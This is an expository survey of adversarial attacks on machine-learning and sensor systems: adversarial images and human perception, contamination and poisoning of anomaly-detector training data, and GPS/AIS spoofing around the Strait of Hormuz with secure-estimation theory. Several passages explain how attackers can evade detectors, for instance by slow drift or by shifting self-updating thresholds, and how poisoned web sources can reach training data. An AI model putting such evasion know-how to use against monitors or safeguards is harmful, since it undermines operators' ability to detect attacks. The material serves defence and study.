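Some evidence suggests that making a network more robust may also make it more human-like, even though human-likeness doesn't guarantee robustness. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes images altered as much as possible without changing a network's response. People recognised these images much better when they came from an adversarially trained network than from a standard one. In *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations* (2023), Harrington, DuTell and colleagues studied how networks represent successive frames of a video. In human vision, this representation follows a straighter path than the raw pixels do. Adversarial training had the same effect on classifiers, whereas copying early stages of human vision straightened the path in a network's first layers but not always in later ones.

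Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more stringently in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They searched for images on which two of four highly robust ImageNet classifiers, among the most robust available, confidently disagreed. An evolutionary algorithm varied the input to an image generator until, for instance, one classifier confidently labeled the picture a lion and the other a race car. This produced 1,008 images, covering all six pairs of classifiers. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each image.

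People largely agreed with one another, with the majority answer of nine viewers matching the tenth viewer's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. On images built to make two classifiers disagree, each classifier matched people's choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, about the same as guessing. Their match with people stayed near chance even on images where all ten people agreed.

The four classifiers had to match people's choices 50% of the time on average, because the two classifiers in a pair always gave opposite answers and people had to choose one of them. A single classifier could still have done well at the expense of the others. In a simulation, Reznik and colleagues found that a classifier with human-like judgement would have scored about 86% on the same images, well above any of the four.

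A comparison with 17 other robust classifiers avoids this constraint, because Reznik and colleagues had not used those classifiers to make the images. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust classifiers did not agree noticeably more with people, though a sample of 17 could miss a moderate link. The images were unusual by design, so agreement is probably higher on ordinary photographs.

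Adversarial training was unlikely to prevent these disagreements. It makes a classifier's answer stable within a small distance of each training photograph, but doesn't determine where the boundary between lions and race cars should lie further away. An attacker who can replace the whole scene, for example with a decoy, is not limited to the region that the training protects.

### Changes that mislead people too

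Adversarial images can fool people too. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reports that image changes designed to fool several networks at once also made people choose the wrong class more often when they had little time to look. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) puts the loss in people's accuracy at about 10%, with viewing times of 60 to 70 milliseconds. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) likewise found that subtle changes made to fool networks can influence people's judgements.

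The size of the effect depends heavily on the experiment. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reported that people could reliably anticipate which label a machine would give an adversarial image, even one that looked like television static. But anticipating a machine's mistake is different from making it, and a short list of possible answers makes guessing easier. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement between people and networks fell almost to chance once the experimenters controlled for the choice of images and answer options.

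In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), people sorted pictures into nine categories. Small changes to the pictures that fooled ordinary networks barely affected people's answers, but changes of similar size designed to fool adversarially trained networks disrupted them severely. The strongest effects came from changes much larger than the maximum used in training, though still smaller than the typical difference between two natural photographs. To fool the adversarially trained network, the attack had to change features that people also use.

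Fort gives an informal example within the usual budget of 8/255. A lecture audience saw two pictures that had fooled a strong version of the multi-resolution defence and chose a label for each from a short list. Most people took an altered house for a road and an altered sea for a mountain, as the model had. Two pictures and a short list of answers prove little, but if a model makes the same mistakes as people, a human inspector who checks its decisions will catch fewer of them.

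### Simple visual mistakes in frontier models

Large multimodal models learn from far more images than any of the networks above, and they still make visual mistakes that people rarely make. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model sees a group of coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

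The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and closely related versions of a question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses in current models.

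Nobody was trying to fool the models in either test. But Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so their results overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general.

Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with visual questions than with text. In Endsley's terms, the visual errors are failures of perception, the first level of situation awareness, while reasoning belongs mainly to the higher levels. For example, a model that miscounts the boats ahead of a ship can reason correctly about their courses and still leave one out.

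## What if the data that define normal are already corrupted?

PatchGuard, COBRA and the other defences against altered images all learn from normal examples that someone has checked. Industrial plants and computer networks rarely have such data. Their engineers usually train a detector on weeks or months of stored records and assume that nothing hostile happened in that time. But *Deep Learning for Network Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination* (Nkashama, Félicien and colleagues, 2024) points out that an intruder may already have been active. An attacker may also have planted records. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) adds more ordinary causes of contaminated data, such as a missing label, an attack logged with the wrong start time or two files merged carelessly.

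### How attack records move the threshold

Suppose a pressure gauge normally reads 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. The detector raises an alarm when a reading is more than three standard deviations above the mean, which is above 56. An attack pushes the reading to 60. If a share c of the training records come from such attacks, the mean rises by 10c and the variance (the square of the standard deviation) becomes

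(1 − c) × 2² + c(1 − c) × 10².

| Attack records in the training data | Mean | Standard deviation | Threshold | Alarm at 60? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0 | 2.00 | 56.0 | Yes |
| 1% | 50.1 | 2.22 | 56.8 | Yes |
| 5% | 50.5 | 2.92 | 59.3 | Yes |
| 10% | 51.0 | 3.55 | 61.6 | No |

The mean hardly moves, so most of the rise in the threshold comes from the standard deviation, which a few distant readings can inflate. If the engineer used the median and the typical distance from it instead of the mean and standard deviation, the threshold would be only about 57 with 10% contamination, and the detector would still catch the attack.

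Contamination affects a memory bank differently. One attack record in the bank gives an identical attack a distance of zero, however many normal records surround it. An autoencoder probably falls in between, since it rebuilds an attack better the more often the attack appears in training. In each case the detector starts to miss particular anomalies. *IMPACT* (2026) explains that models trained on contaminated data accept new anomalies that resemble the contaminating ones.

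### From network traffic to a water plant

Nkashama and colleagues added attack records to the training data of six deep-learning detectors for network traffic, then measured each detector's F1 for attack records. On KDDCUP, a dataset more than 20 years old, 12% contamination cut an ordinary autoencoder's F1 from 93.8% to 69.9%. DAGMM, which fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the training data, fell from 93.8% to 40.7%. A third detector, DSEBM, lost only four points on KDDCUP but 15 on a revised version without duplicate records.

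Ozbek and colleagues ran a broader comparison in August 2026, with 11 detectors and the Secure Water Treatment data. These come from a small working purification plant, and about 12% of the 450,000 records date from attacks. Each record holds 44 process values. The researchers contaminated the normal training records in three ways:

- **Random injection** adds attack records chosen at random.
- **Similarity-targeted injection** adds the attack records closest to the average normal record.
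- **Feature noise** disturbs some of the normal records, typically by about 15% of each value's usual spread.

They altered or added records equal in number to between 1% and 10% of the clean training set, then set each detector's threshold on clean, labelled data and tested the detector on clean data.

| Detector | Basis of the score | F1, clean training | Attacks missed, clean training | Largest fall in F1 (points) |
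|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM-AE | Error in reconstructing a sequence | 88.1% | 20% | 44.2 |
| LOF | Density compared with neighbours | 87.6% | 14% | 66.0 |
| ABOD | Angles to neighbours | 87.4% | 20% | 67.4 |
| Autoencoder | Error in reconstructing one record | 86.7% | 20% | 30.2 |
| KNN | Distance to the fifth-nearest record | 84.8% | 23% | 64.8 |
| SVM | Boundary around the normal data | 81.4% | 29% | 6.8 |
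| PCA | Error after linear compression | 81.3% | 31% | 4.5 |
| HBOS | Histogram of each value | 77.1% | 34% | 0.7 |
| CBLOF | Distance to clusters | 75.4% | 39% | 18.2 |
| Isolation forest | Ease of separating a record by random splits | 73.3% | 42% | 0.0 |
| MCD | Mahalanobis distance from a trimmed centre | 72.6% | 32% | 12.6 |

Random injection did the most damage. At 1%, it reduced F1 to about 44% for LSTM-AE, 40% for LOF, 34% for KNN and 31% for ABOD. The last three score a record by comparing it with a few nearby training records, so they share the weakness of a memory bank. In their worst conditions, their F1 was between 20% and 22%, about what a detector would get by raising an alarm for every record. The most stable detectors summarise the whole training set, which dilutes the effect of a few bad records.

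The isolation forest's performance did not drop when its training data were contaminated, but it missed 42% of attacks even with clean data. PCA and SVM are a reasonable compromise here, since they missed about 30% of attacks and contamination never lowered their performance by more than seven points.

The fall at 1% probably overstates the danger from attacks unlike those in the training data. For most detectors, Ozbek and colleagues split the records at random, so neighbouring moments of one attack could appear in both the injected records and the test. Many injected records may therefore have been near-copies of test attacks. The results apply best to an attacker who repeats an attack the plant has already recorded as normal.

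However, nobody optimised the contamination to do harm. Choosing records close to the average normal one was often less damaging than choosing at random, and the feature noise had little effect but was also mild. The stability of PCA is especially uncertain. Ozbek and colleagues cite earlier work in which deliberate poisoning distorted PCA-based detectors.

### Detectors that keep learning in use

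A detector trained on clean data can still go wrong later, because normal inputs change. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured this in 96 settings with images, text and documents. A threshold set once on training data, for a target false-positive rate of 10%, produced a rate of 19.4% in use because later normal inputs varied more than the training data.

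Letting the detector update itself during use could help, but it would have no labels to learn from. One published design stores a fixed fraction of every batch, choosing the inputs that look most like outliers, and gives new inputs a higher outlier score if they resemble the stored ones. If the detector must store ten inputs from a batch of 100 that contains only one outlier, at least nine of the ten will be normal. Normal inputs that resemble those nine then get higher scores, which makes the detector more likely to store them too.

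Balachandran calls this self-poisoning. It was severe when outliers were rare and arrived in bursts, as they often do in practice. In those conditions, more than 90% of the store was normal data, and AUROC averaged 16.3 points lower than for the same detector without updates. A repeat with new random seeds gave a loss of 11.4 points.

The mathematics resembles that of an epidemic. Let ρ be the share of wrong entries in the store. Balachandran found that the chance that the next entry is wrong is close to a + bρ, where a is the error rate with a clean store and b measures how strongly old mistakes cause new ones. The store settles when new entries are wrong as often as existing ones:

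ρ = a + bρ, and therefore ρ = a / (1 − b).

This holds if b is below 1, with ρ capped at 100%. If b is 1 or more, wrong entries eventually fill the whole store for any a above zero. With a = 0.02, the store ends up 4% wrong if b = 0.5, 20% wrong if b = 0.9 and entirely wrong if b = 1.

No setting crossed that threshold. The overall values of b lay between 0.929 and 0.959, but even there a small a is enough to ruin the store. Pooling all the data gives a = 0.048 and b = 0.947, for which the formula predicts 91% wrong entries. The values vary greatly with the share of outliers among the inputs:

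| Outliers among the inputs | a | b | Wrong entries predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.42 | 88% |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.77 | 74% |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.90 | 20% |

When outliers are rare, feedback has little effect, and the store fills with normal data because the detector has to add something from every batch, so breaking the feedback loop would not be enough.

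Balachandran's remedy, WARDEN, removes both the feedback and the quota. It compares each candidate only with a frozen reserve of normal data, so past mistakes can't influence new decisions. With the standard settings, an input must score higher than about 99.4% of the reserve to enter the store, and the requirement is stricter when few inputs in a batch qualify. In the main experiments, wrong entries never exceeded 11.1% of the store, and the false-positive rate averaged 5.6%.

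WARDEN prevents the damage, but on these data its store did not improve detection, and updating the store safely was no better than not updating it at all. When Balachandran switched the store off and gave the whole false-positive allowance to the original score, the detector typically caught 11 percentage points more outliers.

The outdated threshold needs a separate correction, which Balachandran calls CDC. If at most 5% of recent inputs are outliers and the target false-positive rate is 10%, CDC sets the threshold so that no more than 9.5% of all recent inputs exceed it. Even if all of those were normal, they would be at most 10% of the normal inputs, because at least 95% of recent inputs are normal. The full method also allows for sampling error. It kept the false-positive rate below 10% in all 1,695 tests where normal data had changed substantially, but typically caught only two-thirds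 as many outliers as a detector with the ideal threshold.

CDC needs either a fixed upper limit on the share of outliers or an estimate that depends on an assumption. Without labels, a change in normal inputs can look exactly like the arrival of outliers that resemble them.

An attacker can exploit updates. Suppose the pressure detector keeps adjusting its mean to the readings it accepts and raises an alarm at 6 above the current mean. An attacker supplies a tenth of the readings, each just below the alarm limit. These pull the mean upwards until the other nine-tenths balance them, at 0.1 × 6 = 0.9 × the shift, so the mean moves by only 0.67. With half the readings, the attacker could move the mean by 6 and raise the alarm limit from 56 to 62. Balachandran credits Kloft and Laskov (2012) with the first bounds of this kind on how far an attacker can shift such a detector.

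### What the defences assume

WARDEN's guarantees require a clean reserve that still resembles current normal data, and they cover only the store and the false-positive rate. In one test, the attacker moved each outlier three-quarters of the way towards the nearest normal example in the reserve. The store stayed clean, but the detection rate fell from 61.5% to 0.4%.

Data provenance, a record of where data came from and who has changed it, lets engineers exclude doubtful sources. This assumes that the record is accurate and that the trusted sources were recording normal behaviour. Provenance can reveal that someone edited a stored file, but not that an industrial plant was under attack when its instruments recorded the data.

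Engineers can also check whether the data make sense. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) describes a physics-based check on the training data that water utilities contribute to a shared detector. Such a check works only if the attacker can't produce harmful data that obey the physics, and the paper considers attacks that exploit those physical limits.

Filtering removes the most suspicious records before training. According to *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026), the vast majority of robust methods rely on knowing exactly how much of the data is contaminated. If 10% of all records are attacks and an engineer discards the most unusual 5%, at least half of the attack records remain. If only 1% are attacks, at least four-fifths of the discarded records are normal, and the detector may later raise false alarms when similar rare but normal records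 appear.

Filtering also depends on attacks standing out from normal data. Nkashama and colleagues improved a detector that repeatedly sorts its training data into clusters and keeps the tightest ones. On the revised KDDCUP data, 12% contamination lowered its F1 only from 92.4% to 91.5%. On newer traffic, where many attacks resemble normal activity and were already hard to detect, F1 fell from 67.5% to 43.7%.

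Some methods require labels instead of these assumptions. *Multi-Cue Anomaly Detection and Localization under Data Contamination* (2026) presents a method that needs a few labelled anomalies, but not a clean training set or a known contamination rate.

A small, clean test set can at least reveal the problem. In the water-treatment study, a plant that tested LOF on labelled data before installing it would have seen F1 fall from 88% to 40%. A small set is also much easier to check by hand than a whole archive. But someone has to label attack examples correctly, and if the same labelling error affects both the training and test data, the test won't reveal it.

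### Corrupting data as a military strategy

In *The Data Is the Target*, Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue that as armed forces rely more on AI to analyse large datasets, their opponents gain a military reason to corrupt those datasets. The US military uses the Maven Smart System for tasks including targeting decisions in the Iran conflict. Bresnick and Probasco note that Russia, China and Israel are also adopting AI to support military decisions.

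An adversary might be able to corrupt the data without breaking into any system. For example, a navy could send survey ships past an undersea cable every month until a detector trained on shipping records classified such visits as normal. The records would pass provenance checks because they would be genuine.

There is good evidence that people try to corrupt training data, but much less evidence that they have done so to military systems. Bursztein (2018) reported in *Attacks against machine learning* that the most common poisoning attack seen in practice was an attempt to shift a classifier's boundary by polluting its training data. Hershkovitz (2026) describes two cases outside the laboratory in *Data Poisoning Primer*. In 2016, users quickly changed the behaviour of Microsoft's chatbot Tay by interacting with it. More recently, the Russian-linked Pravda Network has placed manipulated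 content in open sources, including Wikipedia, from which developers may later collect training data. Hershkovitz also cites a case in which small changes to medical data misdirected a model for the blood thinner warfarin, which shows that such an attack can work but not that an enemy has used one.

None of these cases involves a military detector. *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Lieber Institute, 2025) proposes that the United States covertly poison adversaries' AI systems, but does not report that it has done so. An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026) says it is unclear whether the US defence department has encountered poisoning in its own systems. The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that none have occurred, because governments may keep them secret and, as Hershkovitz notes, poisoned data may have no visible effect until a crisis or a specific trigger.

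## How can a system trust its picture when some sensors lie?

Anyone with a ship-tracking map can see the effects of false navigation signals. In March 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, screens around the Strait of Hormuz showed supertankers circling over dry land and container ships drifting through a nuclear power plant. Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens* reports that thousands of vessels had navigation trouble within two weeks, while Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* (2026) puts the number at about 1,000. The obvious defence is to compare the satellite position with other sensors. How well that works depends on how many sensors an attacker can corrupt and whether the others are independent.

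### How spoofing put ships on land

GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 km up and broadcast the time. A receiver measures how long each signal took to arrive and multiplies by the speed of light to get a distance. Because its own clock is slightly wrong, every distance is off by the same amount. The measured distance to satellite i is

ρᵢ = dᵢ + c·b,

where dᵢ is the true distance, c is the speed of light and b is the clock error. The receiver has to solve for four unknowns, its three coordinates and b, so it needs four satellites.

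A spoofer broadcasts counterfeits of all these signals from one antenna, timed to fit a position the attacker chooses. Ramsey Faragher, who heads the Royal Institute of Navigation, described the usual sequence to Yachting Monthly. Powerful jamming first drowns out the real signals. The receiver then searches for anything resembling a satellite signal and finds the counterfeits, which are stronger than the jamming. Most current receivers accept them even if they imply a sudden jump to another place and time.

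The counterfeit signals all travel the same extra distance from the spoofer's antenna to the ship. The receiver can't distinguish this from an error in its own clock, so the extra distance changes b but not the calculated position. Two ships 10 km and 40 km from the spoofer therefore get the same false position, and their clocks differ by only a ten-thousandth of a second. This helps explain why clusters of ships appeared to circle together. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, suspects the circles are the default pattern in certain cheap spoofers. He is confident Iran was responsible for the spoofing, though researchers at the university's Radionavigation Laboratory think both sides were probably interfering with satellite navigation.

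An experienced crew soon notices that its GPS is wrong and can find its position with binoculars, radar and the shape of the shoreline. The greater danger came from AIS. Each ship's beacon broadcasts the position from its GPS receiver, so every deceived ship sent a false position to the others. Radar still showed nearby vessels as echoes, but AIS normally supplies the name, course and speed for each echo. The strait is 21 miles wide at its narrowest, 130 to 150 ships pass through on an ordinary day, and a supertanker takes kilometres to slow down or turn.

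Bloomberg Government's *GPS Jamming Floods Strait of Hormuz, Adding to the Fog of War* (2026) attributes the collapse in traffic mainly to missile and drone attacks rather than spoofing. Harding (2026) reports in *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* that the interference was still affecting up to 1,000 ships a day in November. Faragher blames satellite-navigation interference for two groundings and a collision in 2025, which together cost about $100 million.

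### How many corrupted sensors a system can tolerate

Suppose a ship has three independent ways to measure how far it has come along a channel. The true distance is 4 km.

| Source | One source corrupted | Two sources corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Radar echoes from the coast | 4 km | 4 km |
| Radio beacons on shore | 4 km | 9 km |
| GPS | 9 km | 9 km |
| Majority | 4 km | 9 km |

If the crew knows that at most one source is corrupted, the first case has only one explanation, because a true distance of 9 km would require two false readings. In the second case, the same reasoning would make the crew confident in the wrong answer. If the crew allows for two corrupted sources, it can't decide, since 9 km would mean one false reading and 4 km would mean two. It needs five sources to be sure of correcting two false readings.

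Real instruments never agree exactly, so a practical system might take the median instead of a majority vote.

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, proved a general version of this rule. Their model describes a system by its state x, a list of numbers such as position and speed, which changes in a known way:

x(t+1) = A x(t)

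yᵢ(t) = Cᵢ x(t) + eᵢ(t).

Here yᵢ is the reading of sensor i, A and Cᵢ are known matrices, and eᵢ is what the attacker adds to that reading, which may be any size. The attacker corrupts at most s sensors, always the same ones, and the defender doesn't know which. The state is observable from a set of sensors if their uncorrupted readings over time determine it uniquely. Mao, Mitra and colleagues (2021) state in *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* that the defender can always recover the state if and only if it remains observable after any 2s sensors are removed.

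To see why the number is 2s, suppose that without some set of 2s sensors, the remaining ones can't distinguish state a from state b. We can split that set into two groups of s. If the true state is a, the attacker makes the first group report what it would report in state b. If the true state is b, the attacker makes the second group report what it would report in state a. The defender receives the same readings in both cases, so they can't tell the two states apart by any calculation.

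The condition is also sufficient. Suppose two states both fit the readings, each on the assumption that at most s sensors are corrupted. Setting aside the suspects from both explanations removes at most 2s sensors, and the rest fit both states. But if those sensors determine the state uniquely, the two states must be the same. (The theory of error-correcting codes has the same condition.)

When every sensor reads the same quantity, any one of them makes it observable, so the rule requires more than 2s sensors. Having that many is not enough when the sensors measure different things. For example, a ship might have GPS, radar and a log that measures speed. Speed alone doesn't determine where the ship started, so its position is unobservable without GPS and radar. The ship therefore can't correct even one false position, although it has three sensors.

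Detecting a false reading takes fewer sensors than correcting it. Two position sources are enough to detect a large error in one of them, because they will disagree, but the disagreement doesn't show which is right.

### Sources that share a weakness

The theorem assumes that corrupting s sensors leaves the others sound, but one spoofer can corrupt every satellite receiver on a ship at once. Suppose a bridge has two GPS receivers, a chart display fed by one of them, radar, and bearings taken by eye. If each of these five indications of position gets a vote, the spoofer wins three to two. If indications that a single attack can corrupt share one vote, then GPS, radar and eyesight get one vote each, and the spoofer loses two to one.

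Faragher therefore advises crews not to check one satellite receiver against another. The Royal Institute of Navigation surveyed more than 100 experts and 300 captains for a report on interference, according to GPS World's *RIN report*. When it asked how crews had confirmed that their systems were back to normal, the two most common answers were another satellite fix and radar. More than a tenth of respondents said interference had led them into unsafe or unlawful situations.

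Radar is a better check, though not always a fully independent one. The Radionavigation Laboratory notes that GPS also sets ships' clocks and regulates radar equipment, and Faragher warns that radars sometimes lock up in areas of interference and need a reset. Humphreys recommends radar disconnected from GPS. False time can also affect equipment far from the bridge. Faragher mentions ships whose oily-water separator, which cleans waste water, depends on a satellite receiver for the time.

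Copies of AIS data have the same problem. If three shore stations receive a ship's broadcast, their agreement confirms that the ship sent it, but all three copies of the position come from the ship's GPS receiver.

### Recovering the state when most sensors are corrupted

*State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (Liu, 2025) appears to overturn the limit of one half. In its example, a system recovers its state despite attacks on four of its six sensors. The state consists of four numbers, and each sensor reads the sum of two of them. Because the numbers influence one another over time, four successive readings from any one sensor are enough to work out the whole state.

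Liu calculates the state six times, once from each sensor. The four corrupted sensors give four different wrong answers, while the two uncorrupted ones both give (25.2, −16.2, 123.3, 4.9), so the true state is the answer that appears twice.

This method requires at least s + 2 sensors, and the state must remain observable after any s + 1 of them are removed. The model must be exact and the readings free of noise, since otherwise even the sound answers would not match exactly. The attacker must also produce fewer matching false answers than there are sound sensors, of which this example has two.

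An attacker who controls four sensors could meet that target by choosing one false state and making each sensor report what it would read in that state. The four matching false readings would outnumber the two true ones. In Liu's example, the attacker instead adds unrelated errors, including values near 2,000 and 3,000 and a sine wave. Liu argues that coordination is very hard because the attacker would need to know the system's matrices, solve the resulting equations and alter the right sensors at the right moments. But Mao and colleagues assume an attacker who knows everything about the system and can coordinate all the corrupted sensors. Liu's method works against weaker attackers, so it doesn't refute the earlier theorem.

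*Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) explains what a defender can still know when more sensors are corrupted than the theorem allows. If the state stays observable after any s sensors are removed, but can become unobservable after 2s are removed, the readings narrow it down to a finite list of possibilities that includes the truth. A controller can then choose an action that is safe for every state on the list. For example, a ship that may be at either 4 km or 9 km, with rocks at 10 km, can slow down as if it were at 9 km. This avoids the rocks in either case, but loses time if the ship is at 4 km.

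Compiling the list can take too long for a system that must react immediately. If up to 10 of 40 sensors may be corrupted, there are about 848 million possible sets of 10 to consider. Mao and colleagues proved that finding the state is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Tan and colleagues avoid the full search by calculating a cautious limit on the controller's actions, which can be stricter than necessary.

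### Checking sensors, time and physical law

A consistency check compares a sensor reading with a prediction and raises an alarm if the difference, which serves as an anomaly score, is too large. The prediction can come from another sensor, earlier readings or physical limits on how an object can move.

On 10 March 2026, ships off the United Arab Emirates appeared to sail towards the Strait of Hormuz in long straight lines. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the tracking company MarineTraffic identified the tracks as false partly because they conflicted with the ships' reported headings. A loaded tanker pointing north is very unlikely to be travelling east at 12 knots. Spoofed GPS need not affect a ship's heading, which usually comes from a compass.

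Comparing readings over time catches sudden changes. If a ship's reported position jumps 40 km in ten seconds, the ship would have to be moving at 4 km per second, faster than any ship can travel. Even so, Kassas writes in *GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals* that ships have reported positions on land or miles from their true locations without triggering alarms. A simple comparison with a map would have caught the positions on land.

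A patient attacker can stay within such limits. Suppose software compares the speed implied by GPS with the speed in the ship's log and raises an alarm when they differ by more than 0.5 metres per second, a margin that allows for currents. An attacker who drags the GPS position sideways at 0.3 metres per second never triggers the alarm, but after an hour the position is wrong by more than a kilometre. Radar bearings on the coast would reveal the error, because they measure position directly.

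Liu's second method also calculates a candidate state from every set of sensors that could be uncompromised, then keeps only the candidates that change over time as the model predicts. In the six-sensor example, one of 15 candidates passed, and it was the true state. But Liu proves that a false state also passes if the attacker makes it change according to the same model.

Perfect agreement between sensors can be a sign of deception. Receivers at the bow and stern of a 300-metre tanker should give positions 300 metres apart. If both lock onto a spoofer with one antenna, they give the same position. An attacker could defeat this check by using several antennas, but that would take more equipment and planning.

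Checks based on the pattern of a known attack go out of date quickly. heise's *Iran War* reports that the false tracks in the Gulf changed from circles to zigzags within about a week. Software that looked only for circles would have missed the new pattern, but comparing the tracks with compass headings could still have worked.

In November 2026, tracking websites showed a nonexistent Iranian supertanker called *Khat Shekan* sailing past the US naval blockade outside the Strait of Hormuz. Whoever was responsible probably didn't need to deceive a GPS receiver, since a forged AIS message can contain any position. gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) reports that the vessel had no track record and was on an unlikely course. FleetLeaks' *Spoofed AIS Tanker Signal Poses as Iranian Ship at Hormuz* (2026) reports that satellite images showed no ship making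 the reported movements. A missing history and an odd course justify only suspicion, since new ships also have no history. The satellite images were much stronger evidence because a forged radio message can't alter them.

### False evidence for two sensors at once

Self-driving cars usually combine cameras with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. This technique, called sensor fusion, merges data from the sensors into one estimate of the surroundings. It should offer some protection against deception, because an object that exists only in false LiDAR data will be missing from the camera image.

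In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) tested what happens when an attacker fakes both the LiDAR and the camera data. In each of 400 scenes from KITTI, a standard collection of recorded drives, they chose a spot 20 to 40 metres ahead of the car. They added a cluster of LiDAR points shaped like a car or pedestrian there, and pasted a matching picture into the camera image at the corresponding pixels. They counted the attack as a success if the fusion model reported the right kind of object in the right place with a confidence above 0.5.

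The attack succeeded in 342 of the 400 scenes, or 85.5%. The model accepted 88% of the false cars, with an average confidence of 0.75, and 83% of the false pedestrians, with an average confidence of 0.56. Khan and Hasan suggest that the false cars worked better because cars are larger and produce more LiDAR points.

Khan and Hasan report no test with only one of the two sensors falsified, so their experiment doesn't show how much the agreement between the sensors contributed to the result. Their model uses PointPillars, a detector designed for LiDAR alone, so the false LiDAR points may have caused most of the effect. They also simulated the data a successful attack would produce, not the attack itself. On a road, the attacker would have to aim an infrared projector and a LiDAR spoofer at a moving car, work out how its camera and LiDAR are aligned, and get both signals into the same scan,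 which lasts about a tenth of a second.

Still, the theorem gives good reason to think that a real attack of this kind would be hard to detect. Comparing two sensors can expose a false reading only if they disagree. A radar that showed an empty road would disagree with the other two sensors, but a majority vote would still favour the false pedestrian. The cautious approach of Tan and colleagues may not help either, since braking hard for a pedestrian who isn't there is dangerous if a lorry is close behind.

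### Navigating by other people's signals

Another defence is to add position sources that a GPS spoofer doesn't affect. Kassas, an electrical engineer at Ohio State University, recommends "security through diversification" using signals of opportunity, which are radio transmissions not intended for navigation, such as those from mobile-phone masts and internet satellites. They are stronger than GPS signals and cover a much wider range of frequencies, so they would be harder to jam or counterfeit all at once. In a US military exercise in the Mojave Desert, Kassas's team used phone masts to navigate a vehicle for nearly five kilometres during GPS jamming, with an error of a couple of metres.

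Phone masts are of little use far out at sea, but Starlink's thousands of internet satellites also cover the oceans. A satellite's signal arrives at a higher frequency as the satellite approaches and a lower frequency as it moves away. The size of this Doppler shift depends on where the receiver is and how it is moving, so measurements from several satellites can correct an estimated position. GPS World's *Modern Northstar* (2026) describes four tests in which Kassas's laboratory used GPS at the start and then did without it.

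| Vehicle | Distance without GPS | Average error without Starlink | Average error with Starlink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, Pennsylvania | 2.25 km | 258 m | 8.4 m |
| Drone, Ohio | 370 m | 47 m | 8.2 m |
| Balloon, New Mexico | 948 m | 83 m | 12 m |
| Ship, Arctic | 8.5 km | 846 m | 123 m |

The ship's result looks better than it is because the comparison was weak. Without Starlink, the ship had only an altimeter, which measures height, and an initial estimate of its direction that the researchers had deliberately set 10 degrees off. That error alone puts the position almost 1.5 km off after 8.5 km. A real ship has a compass and a speed log, so its error would be smaller than 846 metres. An error of 123 metres is too large for steering through a tight channel, but easily small enough to reveal that a GPS position several miles away is false.

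GPS supplied the starting position in all four tests. That position would have been false if the spoofing had already started. An earlier test suggests that a system could do without a starting position from GPS. In that test, a stationary receiver began with an estimate almost 180 km off and used signals from six Starlink satellites to find its position to within 10 metres, though this would be harder on a moving ship.

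The satellites may not be fully independent of GPS either. The Radionavigation Laboratory's *GPS Interference over Venezuela* (2025) cites Humphreys as saying that GPS interference can affect satellites in low orbit, including Starlink's. Several countries are also building or modernising land-based long-range radio navigation, which dates from the Second World War and needs no satellites.

### Why ships keep their old receivers

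Much of the equipment for resisting spoofing already exists. Humphreys estimates that ships' receivers are about 15 years out of date. Some use only GPS on a single frequency, while an ordinary smartphone can receive signals from four satellite systems on two or three frequencies. Some newer ships have better receivers, but refitting a large fleet is slow and expensive.

Insurance discourages crews from using unapproved navigation equipment. A tablet with a better satellite chip might give the right position when the ship's own receiver doesn't. But Humphreys expects that an insurer would probably refuse to pay for a collision if it found that the crew had relied on the tablet. So a crew may not use the tablet when it would help most.

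Better equipment has limits too. Some antennas can detect a powerful signal coming from the horizon, where no satellite signal would be so strong, and block reception from that direction. Export controls used to restrict these antennas, but they are now on the open market. According to Faragher, 10 or 12 jammers may be enough to overwhelm the simpler models. Galileo, the European satellite system, broadcasts authentication data that let a compatible receiver recognise and reject counterfeit Galileo signals. That prevents a false position, but it can't restore a signal lost to jamming.

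Even with the main receiver replaced, other equipment on board still takes its position or time from satellites. Faragher lists emergency beacons, distress radios, autopilots and systems for finding people overboard, and says many of these could work without a satellite fix if manufacturers redesigned the software.

Harding reports that shipping companies have begun retraining crews in traditional navigation. That helps a crew find its own position, but the ship's AIS beacon continues to broadcast whatever position the GPS receiver calculates unless someone corrects the beacon or switches it off.

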